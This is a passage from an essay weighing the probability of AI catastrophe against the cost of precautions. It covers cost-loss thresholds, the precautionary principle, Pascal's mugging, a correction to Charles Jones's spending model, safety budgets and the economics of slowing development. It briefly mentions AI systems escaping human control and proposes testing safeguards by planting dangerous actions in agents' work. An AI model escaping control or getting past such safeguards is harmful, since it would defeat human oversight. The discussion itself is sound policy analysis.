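The rule gives a yes or no for each measure, but when several measures are compared, the best response grows with the risk. Suppose the loss is 1,000 and a government can pick one of three measures. Measure A costs 1 and removes 10% of the risk, B costs 10 and removes 30%, and C costs 100 and removes 60%. The expected total for each is its cost plus the remaining expected loss.

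| Probability of the loss | Do nothing | A | B | C | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 102 | Do nothing |
| 2% | 20 | 19 | 24 | 108 | A |
| 10% | 100 | 91 | 80 | 140 | B |
| 40% | 400 | 361 | 290 | 260 | C |

A costs 1 and saves 100p, so it becomes better than doing nothing once p passes 1%. B costs 9 more than A and saves another 200p, so it becomes the best choice above 4.5%. C costs 90 more than B and saves another 300p, so it becomes the best choice above 30%.

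Measure C is better than doing nothing once the risk reaches about 17%, but B is still the better choice until the risk reaches 30%. Showing that a drastic measure's benefits exceed its costs doesn't justify it if a cheaper measure would provide most of the same benefit.

The figures are invented, but they show which disagreements affect the choice of measure. Of the estimates in the previous section, the superforecasters' 0.38% would lead to no action, the AI experts' 3% to A, the surveyed researchers' 5% to B and Geoffrey Irving's 50% to C. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would choose the same measure as someone who puts it at 25%. The superforecasters' result also depends on which measures are available. A measure that costs 0.1 and removes 3% of the risk would be worth taking from 0.33%, so the superforecasters would take it. This is roughly why believers and sceptics could agree in 2015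 that a couple of bright people should start work.

At 10%, the loss will probably never happen, but spending 10 to reduce the risk is still the best choice. People often treat "unlikely" as a reason to ignore a risk, as though the threshold for action were 50% whatever the stakes. The threshold is that high only when a measure costs half as much as the harm it would prevent.

One objection is that the rule minimises average expense over many occasions, while humanity can go extinct only once. There won't be a long run of AI transitions over which losses average out. Richardson partly answers this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person deciding. Someone who can't absorb a big loss will pay for protection at a lower probability than C/L, as people do when they insure their houses, so the finality of extinction is a reason to act at a lower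 probability. But a precaution can also do permanent damage, and the same reasoning applies to that damage.

### When the preparation has to start

When to start preparing for a danger depends on how long the preparation takes as well as how far off the danger is. If a danger is 50 years away and the defence takes 50 years to build, work has to begin today. In 2019 Stuart Russell responded to the argument that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, a concern Andrew Ng had compared to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asked what people would do if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to begin, because nobody could say in advance how long a defence would take to build.

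With AI, both the time until the danger arrives and the time needed to prepare are uncertain, but the cost-loss rule still applies. Suppose that reliable ways to control very capable AI would take ten years to develop. Researchers would be ready in ten years if they started now and in eleven if they started next year. Someone who sees a 3% chance that such AI will arrive in the year between should start now if a year's head start costs less than 3% of the harm that the preparation would prevent. Starting now can be clearly worthwhile even for someone who thinks the danger is probably 40 years away.

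However, the asteroid comparison makes the case for starting early look stronger than it is. Astronomers would know the object's size, its course and the date, whereas in 2019 nobody knew how the first dangerous AI system would work. Early research might have solved the wrong problem, and Dario Amodei rejects a 2023 pause on similar grounds. That objection is weaker for training researchers and passing laws, which take years however the technology turns out. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio wrote in 2024 that regulation and treaties could take much longer than the few years in which some people inside the leading companies expected human-level AI.

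The claim that AI risks are too far off to act on has also proved unreliable as a prediction. The surveyed researchers gave 2054 as the date when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but it did so in 2026. Anyone who had planned to start preparing ten years before the predicted date would have started in 2044, 18 years after it happened.

### Waiting for proof

Scott Alexander's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (Slate Star Codex, April 2020) asks why newspapers and health officials played down Covid-19 until it was too late. He thought the usual explanation, that they had predicted badly, was too lenient, since the best forecasters had missed it as well. On 20 February, Philip Tetlock's superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, and it did. The American stock market had reached a record high eight days earlier.

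He blamed what people did with the odds, and illustrated it with an odd survey from a forum on probabilistic reasoning. Many of the regulars had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case somebody could one day revive them. They gave this a 12% chance of working. A control group with no interest in the procedure gave it 15%. The people who had signed up were slightly less optimistic than those who hadn't, but they thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the price, while the others seem to have reasoned that 15% meant it wouldn't work. (Alexander allows that both figures may be much too high.)

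Alexander saw the same habit in the advice on face masks. There were few good trials, so American health officials treated "not proven" as "doesn't work" and told the public not to wear masks. Alexander would have put the chance that masks worked at perhaps 80%, which he thought was enough to justify wearing a piece of cloth during a deadly epidemic. He also asked what probability journalists meant by "this probably won't be a disaster". If they meant a 10% chance of disaster, he argued, the headline should have been that there was a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands.

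Alexander's heroes include people whose predictions were wrong. On 6 February the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the virus probably wouldn't become a nightmare pandemic but still might, and she told readers to stock up on food. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had sounded a similar alarm about Ebola in 2014, citing an official projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander counts neither as a failure, which is right under the cost-loss rule. But if a precaution is worth taking at a 10% risk, people who follow the rule may raise nine false alarms for every real one, and the public will judge them by the false alarms.

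The essay's 10% was Alexander's guess at what the experts would have said, while the only forecast he quotes is 3%, for a milestone well short of a catastrophe. Advice to buy extra food is easy to defend at 3%. Quarantines and bans on large gatherings cost far more, and he says they would have been worthwhile at 10% or 20% without calculating whether that is true. He also picked his examples knowing how Covid-19 turned out, and a sample chosen that way favors people who raise the alarm about every outbreak.

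### Treating uncertainty as safety

People who accept that proof is unnecessary can still go wrong by treating uncertainty as a reason to relax. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander calls this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, whose blog is Marginal Revolution (the "MR" of the title).

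In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw where they would lead, and that nobody can foresee where AI will lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely. He distrusted elaborate arguments for doom because destruction is much easier to imagine than the many ways a changed society might hold together, so people get gloomier the longer they argue about it. He also denied that stopping would be safe. In his view, the long calm that Americans had lived through was ending anyway, and a country that refused AI would face the upheaval without AI's benefits and might leave the lead to China. He supported research on making AI do what people intend, and had funded some of it.

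Alexander replies to Cowen's agnosticism by comparing AI to an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. The past doesn't settle the question, because the answer depends on which precedents people choose. About a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but each time a more intelligent human species appeared it replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each of them 1% doesn't help either, since some are much likelier than others and anyone can lengthen the list. He estimated the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

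Alexander's reply is wrong to say that a person with total uncertainty about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Someone could be equally ignorant about "the aliens want to trade", "the aliens want to convert us" and "the aliens want to kill us", but these can't all be 50% likely. His own objection to counting scenarios applies here too. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any probability, high or low, so people have to argue for one.

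Cowen's policy makes sense on the cost-loss rule if he thinks the risk is low. He paid for cheap research and opposed an expensive halt, as someone who put the risk at 2% would do with the options above. His case against stopping is partly that it would cost more than people think, which counts toward C, as do the benefits lost to a delay. He should give his critics a rough upper limit on the risk, because without one nobody can tell which measures he ought to accept.

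Cowen wants a mathematical model of AI risk. In remarks quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he said that people worried about Covid-19 or the climate could point to models and test them against data, while those worried about AI had not produced one in some 20 years. A good model would narrow the range of p, but governments have to choose between A, B and C in the meantime. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner rejected both "shut it all down" and "just go for it", and wanted a crash programme of safety research modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

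### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and environmental regulators have long used the precautionary principle to justify acting without proof. It is a family of rules that differ so much that people arguing about it often have different ones in mind. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) quotes a mild version and a demanding one. Under the mild version, the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The more demanding Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists wrote in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if nobody has established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

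The Rio version fits the cost-loss rule. The rule requires a probability, not certainty, and the words "cost-effective" allow for C, the cost of acting. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, does not object to the Rio version. He accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation and gives spending against terrorism as an example. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* discusses critics who call weak versions trivial because hardly anyone thinks a government must be certain before it acts.

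Sunstein attacks the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he says "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating and not regulating carry risks. A regulator who must avoid every step that might cause harm can't approve a new drug, because it may have side effects, and can't reject it, because patients may die without it. With AI, a company can't prove that its next model is safe, and a government can't prove that banning the model won't lead to deaths by delaying a treatment. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at only one of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and when an outcome is frightening enough they stop asking how likely it is.

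Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, defended the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He reads it as a rule about who has to produce the evidence, so that firms must research the dangers of what they sell. Read this way, the principle does not cause paralysis, provided the regulator sets a standard of evidence that somebody could meet. Harlan Stewart makes a similar demand when he complains that AI companies have reversed the burden of proof. That demand would be close to a ban if a company had to prove that no catastrophe was possible, but much less restrictive if it had to show that its model had passed certain tests.

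Sunstein later offered a narrower rule for catastrophes in *Laws of Fear* (2005). When regulators can't put probabilities on a potential catastrophe, he thinks they may do best to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. He also wanted them to consider costs and to check that the precaution didn't create catastrophic risks of its own. The rule might appeal to people who think p(doom) is meaningless, since it doesn't require a probability. It is less useful if extinction is the worst case under every option, as it would be if a ban in some countries left the most reckless developers in the lead.

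In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel makes proportionality part of the principle. A proportional precaution is consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also count against it. Suppose a campaigner wants to ban advanced AI because extinction is scientifically plausible, and she requires no stronger evidence. If it is equally plausible that a ban would cause extinction by pushing the work into secret military laboratories, her own principle counts against the ban. She can look for evidence that extinction by this second route is much less likely, but then she has to judge the first danger by that stricter standard of evidence too. Or she can propose a measure without this side effect. Efficiency means preferring the least harmful of the measures that pass the consistency test.

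Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the principle to extinction from AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They argue that the principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They note that most of the experts who warn of extinction don't claim it has a high probability. If courts accepted the argument, a government could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to do nothing. It would still need some view of p, r and C to choose between an incident-reporting law and a worldwide ban.

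### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The cost-loss rule breaks down when L becomes enormous, because C/L shrinks towards zero and almost any probability is enough to justify acting. Philosophers illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because the reward would be infinite. In the mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense but finite reward tomorrow. If you doubt him, he raises the offer. As *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?* explains, a promise 10^100 times as large is harder to believe, but not 10^100 times harder, so somebody who just multiplies probability by value eventually hands over the wallet.

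Critics of AI safety say that the field uses the same trick. The comparison is poor for AI risk as a whole. The estimates in the previous section run from 0.38% to 70%, and Bengio says that a 5% median is too high to count as a Pascal's wager. He adds that the losses needn't be infinite for the argument to work. Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* says that people can, with practice, handle probabilities like one in a hundred or even one in 10,000, but mostly confuse themselves when they reason about one in a billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimate is among the highest, has consistently argued against paying the mugger, according to *Pascal's mugging and AI safety*.

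But some arguments about AI do have the same form as Pascal's mugging. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* describes the argument that no finite benefit can outweigh a plausible danger of infinite loss. If a 1% risk and a 50% risk are both plausible, they would call for the same response, however drastic. The response then no longer depends on the estimate, which is a mark of panic. The argument also works in reverse, because AI might prevent some other extinction, such as one from an engineered virus, so both building AI and not building it could lead to infinite loss.

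A subtler version counts future generations. Thing of Things mocks the claim that since septillions of beings may live in the future, a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping them is the most important thing anyone could be doing. Multiplying the two gives a thousand lives, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-sextillion chance from none. The size of L also affects the results at ordinary probabilities. Multiplying the loss in the three-measure example by a thousand, to stand for people not yet born, lowers every threshold a thousandfold. Measure C is then the best choice at any probability of 0.03% or more, so even the superforecasters' estimate would justify it.

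How much unborn people should count is a serious question in ethics, and policy shouldn't depend on the answer unless it has to. A simple check is to redo the calculation counting only people alive today. A measure that is still justified doesn't depend on the dispute about future generations. If a measure is justified only when septillions of unborn people are counted, its supporters should say so.

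The charge of Pascal's mugging has more force against an individual's contribution. One researcher or donor has only a tiny chance of averting an AI catastrophe, but that chance can be estimated from the effect of a larger programme. If a programme of 10,000 researchers would remove a tenth of a 5% risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and each researcher's average share would be one in two million. With eight billion people at stake, that share is worth 4,000 lives in expectation. The estimate depends on whether such a programme would remove a tenth of the risk, which people can argue about with evidence, as they can't with the mugger's promise.

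## Working out how much to spend

The cost-loss rule works when a measure has a known price. A government setting a budget for AI safety also has to decide how much to spend, so it needs to know how much risk each extra dollar would remove. It should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of expected harm. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to find that point. He assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks what share of their income people should give up to lower the chance that it kills them.

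### The price of a small risk of death

Jones weighs money against deaths with the value of a statistical life, a figure that American agencies use to judge road-safety and pollution rules. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million and on average save one life, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agencies estimate what people would pay by asking them, or by looking at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay and at what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

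Jones values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. But people would pay the $100,000 only once, because it covers the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 6% of income a year, which is the most they would pay to remove the entire risk.

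Someone who would pay $1,000 to escape a small risk may be unable to pay 100 times as much to escape a risk 100 times as large. Jones accounts for this in his model by making each dollar given up hurt more as people have less left to live on.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones argues that Americans have already made a sacrifice of this sort. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and people cut back so much on work, travel and shopping that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. If the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, as many experts believe, a comparable sacrifice might be worthwhile. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated, using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, that Americans would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

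He says the comparison has many limitations and that he doesn't want to dwell on it. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. A more important difference for a budget is that people in 2020 could see within weeks whether staying at home reduced deaths, while nobody can observe the chance of an AI catastrophe falling. The pandemic is good evidence that a rich country will bear a large loss to avoid deaths, but it isn't evidence of how much safety the same money would buy from AI researchers.

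### Jones's condition

In the model, a person spends a share s of income on reducing the risk and lives on the rest. The catastrophe either happens or doesn't, once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. Spending more means living on less during those years but having a better chance of enjoying all the years afterwards. The best share satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where δ is the risk and V is the value of the person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

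Jones uses numbers he considers low. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. He puts the risk at 1% and the elasticity at 0.01, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Multiplying 0.01 × 1% × 180 gives 1.8%, and he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be best.

Because the three numbers multiply, a person who thinks the danger is ten times larger and safety work ten times less effective gets the same answer as Jones.

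He then replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve. In his baseline, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what is left of it. He finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Nobody knows the inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low, the spending did very little, or both. From the baseline, he finds that spending should fall to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if the money is a fifth as effective.

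The abstract of Jones's published chapter repeats the main claim of the March 2025 draft, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Jones also gave the same average of just over 8% in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

### An error in the units

On Jones's own inputs, 15.8% of income a year can't be the best amount to spend. He values the life that remains after ten years at about 120 years of income. Spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, which he says would be worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's income. But spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' income and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, worth about 0.4 of a year's income. People would pay roughly four times what the protection is worth to them.

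The draft measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which makes the benefit ten times too large. In consistent units, the best spending at a 1% risk is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of protection. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. Jones's 15.8% is correct for a 10% risk. At a 5% risk, the median among surveyed AI researchers, the figure is 8.3%. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is also too high. The 1.8% needs the same correction, since it is a share of a single year's consumption and amounts to about $1,000 a person in total.

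A result from computer security gives a quick check. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is never more than about 37% of the expected loss (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). If the expected loss is 0.6 of a year's income, the ceiling is about 0.22, or 2.2% of income a year for ten years, which is a seventh of Jones's baseline.

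The table varies one input at a time. The middle column gives the share of GDP that Jones reports for a 1% risk, and the last column gives the solution to his equation with matching units and a 5% risk.

| Change from the baseline | Jones, 1% risk | Matching units, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Spending can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 13.4% |
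| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 12.7% |
| The danger comes in 20 years, not ten | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% | 20.2% |

Every figure in Jones's column is above 5%, so he could call large spending justified in all of these cases. In the last column, either of two pessimistic assumptions about effectiveness reduces the best level of spending to zero. At a 1% risk with matching units, every row would be zero except the one that counts a future generation, which would be about 2.7%.

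So Jones's model supports very large spending by people who put the risk at 5% or more and think that money can remove a good part of it, but it doesn't support his statement that a 1% risk is enough. At a 1% risk, *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a larger figure, at least 10% of consumption a year, but that is what people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely.

### What the next billion buys

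With the fixed elasticity of 0.01, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk, but with the curve none is, because the two versions make very different assumptions about the first money spent.

If the elasticity is 0.01 at every level, going from $1 billion to $2 billion lowers a 1% risk by about 0.007 percentage points. Once spending has reached $100 billion, the same reduction takes another $100 billion. With Jones's curve, an extra $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.00001 percentage points, roughly 600 times less. Neither the elasticity nor the curve comes from data. Jones calls the elasticity "plausible", and for the curve he picked a middle value and tried others around it.

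Lacking measurements, the economist Li Gan fitted the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development goes at full speed. His companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), models a company that moves computing power (compute) from its customers to safety research. The customers lose services worth about two months' use, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If it starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. In Jones's baseline, spending a whole year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk. Someone who believed Gan's numbers would want to spend heavily at once, but those numbers depend on the forecasters' judgements being right.

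Researchers could get better evidence by studying smaller harms. A company could plant known dangerous actions among the work of its AI agents, count how many its safeguards miss, and see how quickly the misses decline as it spends more. This would at least show whether extra spending starts to help less after the first few million dollars or after the first few billion. It wouldn't show whether the safeguards would hold against a much more capable system trying to get past them. Forecasters could also give two estimates of the risk, one with a $10 billion safety programme and one without it. Todd's scoring of AI forecasts suggests treating these estimates with care, but people who disagree about a budget could see whether they disagree about the danger or about how much the programme would reduce it.

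Safety spending can also do harm. Research that makes a model easier to control often makes it more useful, which speeds up development of the next one. If that effect is large enough, some safety spending increases risk overall, a possibility that none of Jones's simulations includes.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley approach the problem as a government department would. They choose a package of measures, estimate its cost and ask whether the lives it saves are worth more. They want an argument that a democratic government could use, so theirs doesn't depend on counting the trillions of people who may one day exist.

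They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war) and get a risk of about 1.85% per decade, and roughly a 1% chance that the average American dies this way within ten years. The package costs under $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money is for biological defences, such as a network to test waterways and sewage for new pathogens, and no more than $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

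Thornley and Shulman assume that the package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average. They value this benefit at $646 billion, using the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and the highest official discount rate, 7% a year. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth its cost even if only their benefits are counted.

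Shulman and Thornley don't really defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine many worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, which restates the assumption. The package would still break even at about 0.06 points, so they have some room for error, but not much. If the true figure is 0.02, the conservative version of the calculation fails.

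The AI part of the package is easier to justify. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion is well spent if it removes about one part in 650 of the assumed AI risk. Under the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, or about 0.05% a decade, it would have to remove roughly 3% of the risk. A sceptic could reject the spending by arguing that the programme wouldn't achieve that reduction, but the low risk estimate alone isn't enough to reject it.

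Some people object that the method spends too little. If the end of humanity would be a far greater loss than the deaths of eight billion people, a budget that counts only those deaths leaves out most of the harm. Shulman and Thornley answer that the extra money would achieve little, because precautions reduce one another's value. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen gets loose and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either one alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only a quarter of a point more. They may be right about the measures they list, but their answer is weaker for AI, where their list is short and researchers don't yet know which measures work.

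### What people actually spend

Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but it has grown a great deal since. The 2025 figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's main donors, add up to about $550 million, of which $400 million came from one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The expected amounts for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion.

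The totals are rough. The $400 million counts only grants that Coefficient Giving has published. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double the amount for the first six months, and the figure for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. Some money may be counted twice, since one funder's grant can pay for another's. The grants cover policy work and training as well as research.

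*A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that governments have spent more on AI safety than philanthropists since around 2023, and attributes the change to national bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It separately counts about $268 million of investment in safety start-ups. These investors expect a profit, so their money will go to the kinds of safety that customers will pay for.

Company spending is the hardest to count. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Both figures are on the low side, because the company counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*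 estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of compute in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million, or some $700 million over a year. Anthropic may therefore have spent more on safety compute alone than all the philanthropists in the digest gave in 2025. But this estimate applies one week's share to six months of costs, probably including some computing that Anthropic wouldn't call research. It also leaves out salaries. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gives no figure for safety spending and calls the returns on it unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

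Including governments and the other AI companies, whose spending is largely a guess, the world probably spends $3 billion to $6 billion a year. Jones's minimum of 1% of American GDP would be more than $310 billion. Philanthropists alone expect to spend more in 2026 than the roughly $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley allowed for AI. Shulman and Thornley's calculation is a good argument for current spending, but whether to spend ten times as much depends on what the next billion would achieve, which they did not try to estimate.

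### Whether the money could be used

The 1% would be hard to spend on research. It is more than all private investment in AI in the United States in 2025, which was $285.9 billion according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Divided among the roughly 18,500 researchers Grace's team reached for its survey, it would come to about $17 million each per year. Some of it could go to compute, particularly now that AI systems do a growing share of research, but Anthropic's whole compute bill for 2026, at the rate of the first half, is about $18 billion. Somebody would also have to check the results, and a hurried programme would hire people who don't know which ones to trust.

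Governments could instead increase their safety spending in stages, doubling it each year if independent reviewers found that the latest money had paid for useful work, and holding it steady if they didn't. Even if it doubled every year, a $5 billion budget would take about six years to reach $310 billion. People who expect very powerful AI in 2027 or 2028 will find that far too slow, and they have a point, because safety spending can't help if it comes after the danger.

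Money can also go on defences that don't depend on understanding AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of $18.4 billion to build a pathogen-detection network and $10.4 billion a year to run it. The network would help against viruses designed with AI as well as natural ones, but would do much less against an AI system that had escaped human control.

The 4% of GDP in Jones's Covid-19 figure was income that people gave up by doing less, not a budget that an agency had to find projects for. If AI companies trained new models more slowly, the lost income would count as spending on safety in the same sense, and it could reach hundreds of billions of dollars without anyone hiring a researcher.

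## Deciding whether to slow AI development

Slowing AI development would require giving up more than any other precaution under discussion, and it is the one people most often call panic. After Amodei asked for a slowdown in September 2026, Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson replied, "We don't need everybody to panic right now", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

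Most of the harm from delaying AI is the loss of the good it would have done in the meantime. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die every year. Suppose, generously, that very capable AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to about 31 million more deaths, while extinction would kill more than eight billion people. By the cost-loss rule, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. It is not worthwhile for anyone who shares the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, because even removing all of the risk would fall just short. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, it is worthwhile if it removes more than about a twenty-fifth of that risk.

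This calculation leaves out two factors that economists have studied: income, which AI might raise enormously, and how much risk a year's delay would remove.

### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year that people use it, a figure he made up. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. The risk from one more year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep using it. As they get richer, they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from extra money, so they should stop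 when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and Jones finds that people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having run a 4% risk. If the danger is 2% a year, they shouldn't start in either case, because the expected loss each year is 2% of six years' consumption, or 12% of one year's, which is more than the 10% growth the AI provides.

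In Jones's other model, people gamble only once, when AI arrives, and he calculates the largest risk worth taking. If AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, the limit is 35% with a risk-aversion coefficient just above 1, but 4.9% with a coefficient of 2. Growth above 10% hardly changes the second figure, because at that coefficient well-being has a ceiling of 7 in Jones's units and Americans are already at 6. If incomes otherwise stood still, infinite consumption would be worth a one-in-seven risk, but ordinary growth would carry people towards the ceiling anyway, so the limit is 7.1%.

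Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. If AI also cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, people would live for 200 years on average instead of 100. With the weight Jones gives to later years, this would make the future worth a third more, so people should accept up to a 25% chance of extinction to get it. Including income growth raises the limit to 29%, compared with 4.9% for growth alone. Medical progress is therefore a stronger argument against a slowdown than higher income.

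Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He admits that many people think extinction is worse than that, and adopting their view would lower all his limits.

### The 0.28% limit

*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a much lower limit for acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and must decide whether to develop AI that can do all work and will take over the important decisions. They assume that growth reaches 30% a year and use a coefficient of 1.5. The planner should then go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%, so even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too high. If extinction is certain but comes later, the planner should go ahead only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising with consumption, the planner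 should never go ahead.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Jones, growth only | Jones, with the death rate halved | Growiec and Prettner, growth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones's model) | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | not given | not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | not given |

Growiec and Prettner's limit is lower than Jones's mainly because they put a far higher value on life. They also assume faster growth, which on its own should raise their limit. Their results follow if today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than being dead, which would put that level at roughly $1 a year. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or some $18 million. That is around 70 times the figure Jones takes from official values. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption,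 as in Jones's paper, the same inputs give a limit of about 16% with a coefficient of 1.5 and 8% with a coefficient of 2.

They point out that people may accept more risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, because a person who dies can leave children behind. That is a reason to set the value above six, but they offer no argument for setting it 70 times higher.

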